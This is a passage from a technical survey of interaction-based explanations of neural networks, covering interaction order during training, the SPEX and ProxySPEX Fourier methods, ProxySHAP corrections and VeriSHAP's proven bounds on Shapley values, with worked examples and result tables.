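Across three architectures and both image datasets, every biased network's accuracy was within 2.7 percentage points of the normal network's. Middle-order networks did about as well as the others, so a network can classify well while relying on contexts that normally trained networks use little.

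The low-order networks had the smallest loss gaps, which Deng and colleagues interpret as better generalization. These networks also fitted the training data less closely, with a training loss of 0.188 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.016 for the normal network. The gap may be smaller partly because the suppressing loss discourages confident predictions, and a wrong prediction adds much more to the test loss when it is confident.

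The 2025 paper ranks the high-order networks first for fitting the training data. The results for the tabular networks support this, but those for AlexNet don't. The high-order AlexNet had the same training loss as the normal one on CIFAR-10 and a higher loss, 0.027, on Tiny-ImageNet.

The differences in robustness are larger, especially on the census data, where an eight-layer network's adversarial accuracy was 39.33% with normal training and 2.02% with the high bias. But even the low-order networks' adversarial accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing on these two-class problems. The experiment also changed more than the context sizes, since only the biased networks were trained on masked samples. Deng and colleagues caution that order does not fully determine robustness, because training on adversarial examples also makes interactions harder to disrupt.

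Another test compared masking random patches of an image with masking only its edges, which keeps the central object intact. High-order networks were much more accurate when the centre was intact, while low-order networks were about equally accurate in both cases or more accurate with random masking. High-order interactions therefore seem to help a network use the arrangement of an object's parts.

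### Small interactions come first in training

Studies that count the inputs in each interaction are more relevant to a limit on order. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tracked AND and OR interactions as image, language and three-dimensional object classifiers trained. Before training, middle-sized interactions had the largest total effect. Training first removed most of the middle-sized and large interactions and strengthened the small ones. Larger interactions then gradually returned, starting around when the gap between training and test loss began to widen.

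This initial peak at middle sizes and the bottleneck seem like opposites, but both can arise because middle-sized sets and contexts are the most numerous. Ren and colleagues add up absolute effects over all sets of a given size, which raises the values for middle sizes, while the multi-order interaction averages positive and negative effects over contexts, which lowers them.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, found that the interactions added during overfitting also peak at middle sizes. They propose that interactions that generalize weaken steadily with size, while those that don't peak at middle sizes. Zhang and colleagues found a similar order of learning in a VGG-16. After 8 of 256 passes through the data, its interactions mostly involved one or two inputs, and many of these already recurred in a network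 trained on separate data.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence from language models in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made artificial copies of a collection of Wikipedia articles that preserved only interactions among up to a chosen number of words, then trained a small BERT-like model on the real text and tested it on the copies. The model's loss on copies limited to interactions among few words stopped improving after about 60 passes through the data, but its loss on copies that included interactions among more words continued to fall. In this experiment, the interactions among more words that the model learned late in training were useful for predicting new text.

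### What a limit on order would cost

Rende and colleagues also tested models with a simplified form of attention. However long it is trained, such a model with L layers can represent interactions among at most 2^(L−1) + 1 words, counting the word it predicts. The training data were artificial sequences governed by four-way interactions. A one-layer model reached only the accuracy of the best pairwise approximation, and a two-layer model only that of the best three-way approximation. Three layers were enough to learn the full pattern.

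The low-order image networks are the nearest equivalent on natural data. Discouraging large interactions lowered their accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, and on Tiny-ImageNet two of the three architectures improved by about 2.5 points. This is encouraging for explainable models with a limit on order, but a penalty still lets a network use a large interaction where it helps enough, which a strict limit would not. A penalized network can also still have up to 2^n dividends, so the penalty provides none of the exactness guarantees or reductions in computation that a strict limit can.

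The bottleneck is no reason for a designer to include very large interactions, because pairs and triples can produce strong effects in large contexts. The order of learning suggests that a limit on interaction size would remove many interactions that arise from overfitting, but it would also remove some useful ones. For example, a limit of five inputs would exclude the six-input interactions that Zhang and colleagues found in both of their VGG-16 networks.

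## SPEX and ProxySPEX: finding interactions among hundreds of inputs

Most counts of interactions in ordinary networks cover about ten chosen inputs per sample, but a film review can have hundreds of words, and a question-answering system may read a hundred sentences. *SPEX* (short for Spectral Explainer; Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for interactions among about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions are large, and it needs tens of thousands of model runs per explanation. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs because it also assumes that large interactions build on smaller ones.

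### Fourier coefficients and dividends

Both methods describe the value function with Fourier coefficients instead of dividends. Unlike a dividend, a Fourier coefficient F(T) counts whichever inputs are present, and its sign depends on whether the number of inputs present from T is even or odd:

v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(T), summed over all sets T.

Each coefficient is an average of all 2^n masked outputs, with the same signs:

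F(T) = (1/2^n) · Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · v(S), summed over all sets S.

In the three-input example, F(∅) is 3, the average of the eight outputs. The other coefficients are −2 for a, −2.5 for b, −0.75 for c, 1.5 for ab, 0.75 for both ac and bc, and −0.75 for abc. A negative coefficient for a single input means that its presence raises the output on average.

To convert coefficients into dividends, let xᵢ be 1 if input i is present and 0 otherwise. The sign attached to T is then the product of (1 − 2xᵢ) over the members of T. Multiplying this out gives one term for every subset R of T, equal to (−2)^|R| times the product of the xᵢ in R, and that product is an AND of R. Collecting all the terms that belong to one set S gives

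I(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T), summed over all T that contain S.

For the pair {a, b} this is 4·(1.5 − 0.75) = 3, as before. The Shapley value of i is −2 times the sum of F(T)/|T| over the odd-sized sets T that contain i, which for a gives −2·(−2 − 0.25) = 4.5. The Banzhaf interaction of S, which averages its interaction equally over all contexts, needs only one coefficient and equals (−2)^|S| · F(S). For {a, b} it is 6, the average of 3 without c and 9 with it. The conversion table in *ProxySPEX* has −2F(S) for sets of every size, which is right only for single inputs and would give −3 for {a, b}.

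Whether dividends or Fourier coefficients give the shorter description depends on the function. An AND of d inputs has one nonzero dividend but 2^d nonzero Fourier coefficients, each 1/2^d in magnitude. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of d inputs are present, has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, ½ for the empty set and −½ for the full set, but a nonzero dividend for every non-empty subset. With three inputs, the dividends are 1 for each input, −2 for each pair and 4 for the triple. The ten-digit parity task that violated the conditions of Ren and colleagues' sparsity theorem has 1,023 nonzero dividends, the largest 512 in magnitude. A function made of a few small ANDs is sparse in both descriptions, because an AND of three inputs has only eight Fourier coefficients.

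### Noise

The main reason to prefer Fourier coefficients is that they are less sensitive to small irregularities in the outputs. A dividend of order k is a signed sum of 2^k outputs. If each output carries independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise in the dividend is 2^(k/2)·σ, or 32σ for a set of ten inputs. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its noise shrinks as the number of outputs grows, reaching σ/32 with 1,024 outputs. Kang and colleagues had earlier designed a sparse search for dividends, but they report that it failed in practice because dividends amplify noise.

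SPEX avoids most of the noise by setting all but a few coefficients to zero. Converting a complete set of noisy coefficients into dividends would bring all the noise back, because the conversion is exact.

The converted dividends have another weakness that averaging doesn't fix. The dividend of a pair depends only on outputs with at most those two inputs present, but a random mask of a 500-word review leaves about 250 words in place. SPEX therefore samples almost none of the nearly empty reviews that define the dividends of small sets of words. The dividends it returns are exact for its fitted formula, but for the network they are extrapolations.

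### Masks that make coefficients collide

SPEX gives every input a label of random bits. The label of a set is the sum of its members' labels, added bit by bit with 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the labels of a, b and c are 01, 10 and 11. Each two-bit pattern defines a mask that keeps the inputs whose labels share an odd number of 1s with the pattern. The masks for 00, 01, 10 and 11 keep nothing, {a, c}, {b, c} and {a, b}, and the outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 6.

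A Fourier transform of these four outputs gives four totals, one for each label, so it can't separate eight coefficients. The sets {a} and {b, c} both have the label 01, so the transform gives only the sum of their coefficients, −2 + 0.75 = −1.25. Calculating this total from the outputs gives the same value, (0 − 1 + 2 − 6)/4 = −1.25.

The collisions are deliberate. In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues use eight-bit labels, which give 256 totals. If a network has 100 large coefficients, about two-thirds of them will share a total only with negligible ones. The method must then identify which set each of these large coefficients belongs to, since a vast number of sets share every label.

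For this, SPEX repeats the masks with some inputs reversed, so that present inputs become masked and vice versa. Reversing a in the example changes the sign of every coefficient whose set contains a, and the total for label 01 becomes 2 + 0.75 = 2.75. The total's change of sign indicates that the dominant coefficient's set includes a.

Reversing inputs one at a time would take 1,000 such shifts for 1,000 inputs. SPEX instead reverses groups of inputs, and the sign changes if an odd number of the set's members are in the group. The groups come from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, and 55 groups are enough for 1,000 inputs.

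SPEX treats the unknown set as a message of n bits, with a 1 for each member, followed by check bits that match the observed signs. It gives the decoder n zeros followed by those check bits. Each member of the set then counts as one error, as does each sign corrupted by smaller coefficients. Kang and colleagues prove that the decoder recovers the set if there are at most t errors, and they set t to 5. The decoder can therefore recover a set of three inputs despite two wrong signs, but the guarantee does not cover a set of six, even when every sign is right.

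SPEX does this with three independent labellings. Once it has decoded a set, it estimates the set's coefficient by averaging over the shifts, then subtracts it from the matching totals in all three labellings. A total that contained two large coefficients may now contain only one, so SPEX can decode it. This process, called message passing, continues until SPEX finds no more sets.

For 1,000 inputs, the three labellings, 256 patterns and 56 versions of each mask (the original and 55 shifts) require 43,008 model runs. An index of order 5 would score about 8 trillion sets of five inputs. With s large coefficients, each for a set of at most d inputs, the computing time grows roughly as s·d·n, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the number of model runs grows only with the logarithm of n. But the user must choose the label length in advance, and if the network has more large interactions than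 expected, too many of them will fall into the same totals.

The lemma about t errors covers one total at a time. It doesn't establish how often a language model's coefficients will meet the condition, or that the search finds every large coefficient. SPEX is based on a 2014 sparse-transform algorithm whose original form failed on every problem Kang and colleagues tried. They leave a theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work.

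### Accuracy on masked text

The evidence for SPEX is therefore experimental. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews, which a DistilBERT model classified as positive or negative, and on two sets of questions, which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were whole sentences. For the questions, the value function measured how readily the model would still generate its original answer.

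Faithfulness is the R² on 10,000 new random masks per sample. The table compares SPEX with the best scores for single inputs and with the best interaction index that was feasible to compute.

| Dataset | Inputs | SPEX | Single-input scores | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | – |
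| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

The single-input scores are a strong baseline. The best are usually Banzhaf values, which Kang and colleagues estimate by fitting an additive formula to random masks, the same task that R² measures. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to interactions. Shapley values must instead add up to the full output, and on the longest reviews their R² was −17.31, far worse than predicting the average output for every mask.

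The 20% gain that the paper reports for long inputs is relative (0.71 against 0.59, for example), and on DROP texts of 256–511 words it was only about 9%. On the longest reviews, SPEX returned an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words, and left 29% of the variation unexplained.

Another test masks the inputs that are most influential according to an explanation and measures how much the output changes. With 32 to 63 inputs, SPEX did better than every other method on DROP and HotpotQA and about as well as second-order indices on the reviews. On longer texts, it did better than the single-input methods.

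In HotpotQA, humans labelled the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the three labelled ones formed SPEX's strongest three-way interaction. Across the dataset, SPEX's top ten interactions contained a larger share of labelled sentences than those of third-order indices. A single labelled sentence counted as an interaction gets the maximum score on this measure, so it rewards finding relevant sentences more than finding the right combinations. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), a comparison of interpretability methods, accepts the gain in faithfulness but notes that researchers have trouble interpreting complex Boolean interactions, which don't correspond directly to existing sources of knowledge.

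One case study gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. There is no reason to pull the lever, yet the model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is good evidence that the four words matter, though replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be a useful control.

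A small Llama model failed the same puzzle for apparently different reasons. In the SPEX analysis, many words in the puzzle's last sentence, about not having stretched, had negative effects. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, even though it should make the right answer easier to find.

### Why boosted trees need fewer runs

About 20,000 runs for a text with 100 inputs is too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues looked for further structure in the coefficients that SPEX finds. They ran SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until R² passed 0.9, then took the largest coefficients, each of which belongs to a set of inputs. For each set, they calculated the fraction of the subsets with one member removed that were also among the sets with the largest coefficients. The average of these fractions, the direct subset rate,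 was always above 80%.

A high figure is easier to reach than it seems. Removing the only member of a single-input set leaves the empty set, so every such set scores 100% as long as the empty set is on the list. A stricter measure, the share of sets with all their subsets on the list, fell somewhat as the list grew but remained high.

A Fourier hierarchy also doesn't imply a hierarchy of dividends. A single AND of five inputs has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset, so it is perfectly hierarchical in Fourier terms even though only the full set of five has a nonzero dividend. We would expect the finding if networks' outputs consist mainly of a few ANDs, as Zhang's group proposes.

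ProxySPEX uses the hierarchy in four steps:

1. It masks inputs at random, each with probability one half, and records the model's outputs.
2. It fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many decision trees in which each new tree corrects the remaining error, to predict the output from the mask.
3. It calculates the Fourier coefficients of the trees exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full list.
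4. If cross-validation favours it, a regression on the recorded outputs then adjusts the coefficients that remain.

The third step works upwards from the leaves of each tree. A leaf has one coefficient, for the empty set, equal to the leaf's value. At a split on input i, the left branch applies when i is masked and the right branch when i is present. Each set's new coefficient is half the sum of its left and right coefficients, and the coefficient for the same set with i added is half their difference (left minus right). For a tree that computes an AND of a and b, this gives ¼ for the empty set, −¼ for each input and ¼ for the pair. A tree of depth d has up to 4^d coefficients, so shallow trees and a cut-off help.

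Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow greedily. Each split uses the input that reduces the error most at that point, so a tree can find a three-way interaction by following the effects of one input and then of two. Parity offers no useful first split, because no single input changes the average output. Butler and colleagues found that trees did poorly on artificial functions with coefficients on ten random sets of five inputs and none on smaller sets. When they added coefficients for all the subsets of those sets, boosted trees did far better than random forests and small neural networks.

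### Ten times fewer runs

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews and DROP texts of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA questions with 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned photographs with 60 to 85 image patches and words. For the captioned photographs, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For the questions, the paper lists Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text but one with 3 billion in the appendix.

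On the reviews and captions, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. It was only roughly three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees also takes time. The speedup should be greater for larger models, where the runs take up most of the time.

The main comparison used between two and eight times n·log₂(n) runs for n inputs, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. Within this range, ProxySPEX was 15–25% more faithful than the lasso, a sparse additive fit. The lasso stopped improving as the number of runs increased. Removing the inputs ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selected. SPEX beat the lasso in the removal test only on the reviews, because elsewhere it had too few masks for decoding.

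The same procedure works for anything that researchers can switch on and off. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using 300,000 networks that an earlier project had trained on random halves of the data. They converted the results into dividends to find pairs of images that reinforce or duplicate each other. Strictly, a pair's dividend describes networks trained on at most two images, whereas every network in the data was trained on about 25,000. The pairs often look sensible, but their dividends are properties of the fitted trees.

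They also switched off attention heads, the units that pass information between positions in a language model. ProxySPEX used 5,000 random combinations of 96 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to choose which heads to keep, and the model answered history questions more accurately with those heads than with the lasso's choices. The test used 111 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ProxySPEX with an additive method on mathematics problems and found that the additive method located the important heads about as well. The additive method needed 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX had 500 runs for 96 heads, a tenth of the number it had in the original test. Interactions add little when the aim is just to locate a few important parts.

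### What a high R² can miss

Neither method comes with a proof about the network it explains, so users have to rely on the measured R². A high R² on uniformly random masks limits the size of any Fourier coefficient the search missed, because the unexplained variance equals the sum of the squared errors in all the coefficients. At an R² of 0.9, for example, the square of a missed coefficient is at most a tenth of the total variance.

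A high R² does not usefully limit the size of a missed dividend. Suppose a network outputs 1 if a certain word is present, plus another 1 if 20 other words are all present. An explanation that uses only the first word has an R² of 0.999996, because a random mask keeps all 20 words only about once in a million times. In a test with 10,000 masks, the measured R² would be exactly 1 about 99% of the time. But for the complete text, the explanation predicts 1 and the network outputs 2.

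Real networks may not contain ANDs that large, but a milder form of the problem arises whenever a network behaves differently on the full input than with half of it missing. Deng and colleagues found that interactions were weakest when about half the inputs were present, which is what random masks produce. Shapley-based indices give more weight to nearly complete inputs. A user who wants to explain the prediction on the full text should at least check that the fitted formula reproduces that prediction.

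A low R² is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't show which inputs are involved. Butler and colleagues caution that when the trees fit badly, the interactions in them may not represent the model's reasoning.

### Correcting the trees, and the first error bounds

ProxySPEX returns the interactions of its trees instead of the network's. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) address this in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the linearity of interaction indices, which means that the network's score for a set of inputs equals the trees' score plus the score of the residual (the network's output minus the trees' prediction).

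The first part is exact. A mask reaches a given leaf only if it keeps certain inputs and removes certain others, and each of the common indices has a simple formula for a rule of that form. Adding up the leaves' contributions takes time proportional to the size of the trees and avoids the 4^d Fourier terms.

Sampling supplies the second part, and here Thies and colleagues prove a bound. For the Shapley interaction index of a set of k inputs, with k at least 2, the variance of the sampling estimate is at most of the order of

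M² · n^(k−1) / m,

where m is the number of masks and M is the largest absolute value of the function being sampled, here the residual. A constant function attains this rate, so no better general bound is possible for this estimator. With 100 inputs, the factor n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs and 10,000 for triples. The correction can therefore add more error than it removes. In tests on 32 tabular datasets it helped with pairs at up to 90 inputs if there were enough masks, but made triples worse above 30 inputs even with many. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 inputs.

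The bound can't certify an individual explanation. M is a maximum over all 2^n masks, which are too many to check for a long text. The theorem also assumes that the masks are independent of the residual, but ProxySHAP uses the same masks to fit the trees and estimate the residual because this works better in practice.

Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP generally had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by a wide margin. Part of the difference comes from ProxySPEX's cut-off, which kept only the coefficients that made up 95% of the sum of squares. The discarded coefficients can matter because many tiny ones can add up to a substantial interaction, which is also why R² can miss a large AND. Raising the cut-off brought the two methods' errors closer. ProxySPEX also ran with default tree settings, without the search over settings that Butler and colleagues use. Many of the tabular models were themselves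 boosted trees, which favours any method based on trees, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on transformers and other networks.

Two other methods use interactions only to estimate Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses boosted trees to find the large coefficients of odd-sized sets, the only ones that affect Shapley values, and then estimates them by regression. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression behind KernelSHAP, but the gains are smaller with about 60 or more inputs because it can include only a few of the possible terms. Both methods and the corrected form of ProxySHAP are consistent, meaning their estimates approach the true values as the masks come to cover all 2^n possibilities, but this does not guarantee any limit on the error after the first ten thousand masks.

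## VeriSHAP: proven bounds on the Shapley values of ordinary networks

VeriSHAP, which Boetius and colleagues published in 2026, computes bounds that are certain to contain each Shapley value of an ordinary network. The bounds eventually converge to the exact values, but this can take exponential time. Sampling and fitted trees don't bound the error in a Shapley value with certainty, and HarsanyiNet gives exact values only for networks with its own architecture.

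### Bound propagation

VeriSHAP's main tool is bound propagation, a method from neural network verification. Researchers in this field prove statements about a network's output for every input in some range, such as that no small change to a photograph alters its predicted class. Testing examples can't prove this, because the range contains far too many of them. Bound propagation passes the whole range through the network one layer at a time and calculates limits on what each layer can output.

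The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The first term lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but loose, because the difference is always 1. Linear bound propagation tracks how each term depends on x, so x cancels and both bounds equal 1.

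A ReLU whose input might be positive or negative doesn't follow a single line, so the method encloses it between two lines. The gap between them loosens the final bounds. On a smaller range, the ReLU may be always on or always off, and the gap disappears. Verification tools therefore use branch and bound, which splits the range whenever the bounds are too loose and computes new ones for each part. The winner of the 2025 verification competition combined this with linear bound propagation (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), which shares three authors with VeriSHAP, had already applied branch and bound to questions about probabilities.

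To apply these tools to masking, Boetius and colleagues give each input a number m, which is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is masked. The network receives m times the input's value plus (1 − m) times its baseline. If an input could be either present or masked, m covers the whole range from 0 to 1. This range includes half-masked inputs, which never occur in the Shapley formula, but including them barely loosened the limits on three small datasets.

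### Dividing the coalitions

VeriSHAP bounds the Shapley value of input i by grouping coalitions (the sets of other inputs that i can join) into branches. Each branch includes certain inputs, excludes others and leaves the rest undecided. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper limit on i's marginal contribution to every coalition in the branch. VeriSHAP multiplies each limit by the branch's total Shapley weight, then adds the lower limits and the upper limits separately across branches to get a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value.

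If a branch has decided s inputs and included r of them, its weight is

1 / [(s + 1) · C(s, r)].

Boetius and colleagues prove this with an integral, but it also follows from the random order of arrival. The weight is the probability that i arrives after all the included inputs and before all the excluded ones. Among these s + 1 inputs, i must take position r + 1, which has probability 1/(s + 1), and the r inputs before it must be the included ones, which has probability 1/C(s, r). The undecided inputs don't affect this probability, so the weight is easy to calculate even for a branch with trillions of coalitions.

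In the three-input example, the network computes a + 2b + 3ab + 6abc, and c's marginal contribution is 6ab. If the limits are as tight as possible, the search for c's score goes as follows.

1. Before any split, the contribution can be anything from 0 to 6. The single branch has weight 1, so the bounds are [0, 6].
2. Splitting on a gives two branches of weight 1/2. Without a, the contribution is exactly 0. With a, it is still between 0 and 6. The bounds are now [0, 3].
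3. Splitting the second branch on b gives a branch with a but not b, which has weight 1/6 and a contribution of 0, and a branch with both, which has weight 1/3 and a contribution of 6. Both bounds are now 2, the exact Shapley value.

The search never had to separate the two coalitions that exclude *a*. With many inputs, closing a branch early can avoid a very large number of network runs.

VeriSHAP first splits the branches with the largest weight times width, because they account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Splitting the narrowest branches first delays useful bounds but can reach exact values sooner. On Auto, a dataset of cars, splitting the narrowest first gave exact values after 190 seconds, but not even rough bounds before then. Splitting by weight times width gave rough bounds after 52 seconds and exact values after 315.

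### When a branch can close

A branch closes when its two limits meet, which requires the marginal contribution to be the same for every coalition in it. This always holds in a linear network, where linear bound propagation finds the contribution without splitting. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so if one linear piece contains all of a branch's inputs, both with i present and with i masked, the contribution is again constant and the branch closes early.

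Boetius and colleagues also say that the search can stop once the contribution is linear within each branch, but linearity isn't enough for the bounds they define. After the split on a in the example, c's contribution in the second branch is 6b, which is linear in b, but the limits are still 0 and 6.

The published algorithm runs one search for all the inputs, because separate searches would repeat much of the same work. It bounds the output v(S) and calculates every input's interval from those bounds. This makes the condition for closing a branch stricter, since the output itself must be constant. In the three-input example, five branches are enough for all three exact scores, but c's first interval is [−12, 12] instead of [0, 6], because the output can be anywhere from 0 to 12 both before and after c joins. The shared search also no longer finishes quickly on linear networks. If every input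 has an effect, it has to separate all 2^n coalitions before the scores are exact.

### Interactions and the length of the search

The marginal contribution of i is the sum of the dividends of the sets that i completes, so it is constant if i has no interactions. Any variation within a branch therefore comes from interactions between i and the undecided inputs. Doubling all the dividends doubles the width of the bounds, so strong interactions should require more splits to reach a given precision.

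The number of splits the search needs also depends on the pattern of the interactions. Suppose a network outputs 1 only when all of 20 inputs are present. An input contributes nothing unless the other 19 are present, so excluding any one of them closes a branch, and 19 splits are enough to find the input's exact score of 1/20. If the network instead outputs 1 when an odd number of the 20 inputs are present, an input contributes 1 when the number already present is even and −1 when it is odd. A branch then closes only when all 19 other inputs are decided, so the search must separate all 524,288 coalitions.

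Boetius and colleagues don't measure interaction strength, so the link remains untested. They show that the width of the first bounds, relative to the output, predicts how many branches the search will need to narrow them to within 10% of the output (the correlation is 0.956 on logarithmic scales). This lets a user identify a hopeless case early, but it doesn't isolate the effect of interactions, because in the shared search the first bounds are also wide when single inputs have large effects or when bound propagation is loose.

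### An image with 64 regions

Boetius and colleagues applied VeriSHAP to a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They divided one image of a handwritten 2 into an 8 × 8 grid of regions and explained the network's score for the digit 4, with a baseline of zero. The 64 regions have about 1.8 × 10^19 coalitions, but VeriSHAP's bounds were narrow enough after 25 seconds to show which regions mattered, and after 34 seconds it had found all the exact Shapley values.

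This was possible because the output was constant across huge groups of coalitions, so every branch closed when its limits met, without the search having to decide every region. The zero baseline probably helped a great deal. If black pixels have the value zero, masking an all-black region changes nothing, and much of an MNIST image is black. The search took 512 rounds and split at most 4,096 branches in each, so it made at most about 2.1 million splits, roughly the number of coalitions of 21 inputs. The result shows that VeriSHAP can ignore regions that have no effect, but one image with a favourable baseline is weak evidence that it could handle 64 regions that all matter.

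### Results on tables

For tabular data, Boetius and colleagues averaged the network's output over 100 background samples. They compared VeriSHAP with ExactSHAP, which enumerates every coalition. The table gives the median time in seconds for ten samples per dataset. "Within 10%" means that half the width of every interval is at most 10% of the network's output. A dash means that the method ran out of memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

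| Dataset | Inputs | ExactSHAP | VeriSHAP within 10% | VeriSHAP within 1% | VeriSHAP exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| German | 20 | 9 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 | 20 | 25 |
| Default | 23 | – | 127 | 132 | 133 |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 | 213 | 316 |
| Steel | 27 | – | 37 | 322 | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 | 322 | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 | – | – |
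| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 | – | – |

Enumeration was faster up to 20 inputs and then ran out of memory. VeriSHAP reached exact values for up to 25 inputs, or 2^25 coalitions, but this may be due more to how it uses memory than to how cleverly it groups coalitions. If ExactSHAP's 9 seconds for 20 inputs grew in proportion to the number of coalitions, 25 inputs would take about 290 seconds, close to VeriSHAP's 316. Simple interval limits also gave exact values sooner than the tighter linear ones, in 257 seconds instead of 315 on one Auto sample. We would expect this if most coalitions had to be separated anyway, because the extra computation for tighter limits would then be wasted.

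The bounds for larger tables are a clearer advance. At the same rate, enumerating the 2^60 coalitions of the Sonar data would take about 300,000 years, but VeriSHAP bounded the scores within 10% of the output in 13 seconds. This required tight limits. After 400 seconds on one Sonar sample, linear limits gave bounds within 1.1% of the output, while simple intervals gave bounds only within 29%.

Such bounds are more useful when the scores are large. If 60 inputs shared the output equally, each would score about 1.7% of it, and an interval of plus or minus 10% of the output would be too wide to show whether a score was positive. Bounds this wide can identify a few dominant inputs but can't rank the rest.

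VeriSHAP failed to find tight bounds on three other datasets: Hepatitis C with 28 inputs, Lung Cancer with 56 and Online News with 58. The number of inputs doesn't explain the failures, since Sonar has more. Network size doesn't explain them either, since the Lung Cancer network has only two hidden layers of four units each, compared with 32 units per layer for Sonar. Strong or irregular interactions may be the cause, and measuring the dividends on smaller groups of inputs would be one way to check.

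The method isn't limited to ReLU networks. On the Mushroom data, Boetius and colleagues also tested it on networks with two smooth activation functions, tanh and Swish, and on a residual network, in which some connections skip layers. The times are in seconds.

| Network | Within 10% | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17 | 20 | 24 | 25 |
| tanh | 19 | 37 | 61 | 670 |
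| Swish | 18 | 35 | 56 | 70 |
| Residual | 72 | 135 | 188 | 199 |

The tanh network took more than ten minutes to go from bounds within 0.1% to exact values, though few users would need the extra precision. The delay probably arose because a curved function is rarely constant over a whole branch.

Most of these networks are tiny. The main Mushroom network has eight hidden units, and the largest tabular one has three layers of 64 units. In a separate test on Mushroom, using networks with up to 32,768 hidden units, the running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. But those networks had all learned an easy task almost perfectly and probably computed similar functions. A large network trained on a harder task could need many more splits and more time for each.

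### Comparison with sampling

Sampling estimators differ mainly in what determines their error. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) explain in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* that when an estimator averages randomly chosen marginal contributions, its error depends on the size of those contributions. However, each pair of network runs then helps estimate only one score. Estimators that reuse every run for every score have an error that depends on the network's outputs, which are usually larger than the marginal contributions.

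KernelSHAP instead fits an additive formula to the sampled outputs, so its error depends on how badly such a formula fits. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, make this precise for Leverage SHAP, a version that samples all sizes of coalition equally often. With probability at least 1 − δ, its total squared error is at most

ε · γ · (the sum of the squared Shapley values),

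where γ measures how badly the best additive formula fits the outputs. The number of network runs grows roughly as n·log(n/δ) + n/(εδ). For a network without interactions, γ is 0, while for the three-input example it is about 8. In their experiments, the errors of regression-based methods did grow with γ, so for sampling there is a measured link between interactions and difficulty.

Pairwise interactions, however, need not make KernelSHAP's estimates less accurate. KernelSHAP often samples each coalition together with its complement. *PolySHAP* proves that this paired sampling gives the same estimates as fitting a formula with every pairwise interaction, provided there are enough samples to fit it. The remaining error then comes from interactions among three or more inputs.

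Unlike VeriSHAP's interval, Leverage SHAP's guarantee can fail with probability δ and depends on a constant γ, which a user can't calculate without all the masked outputs.

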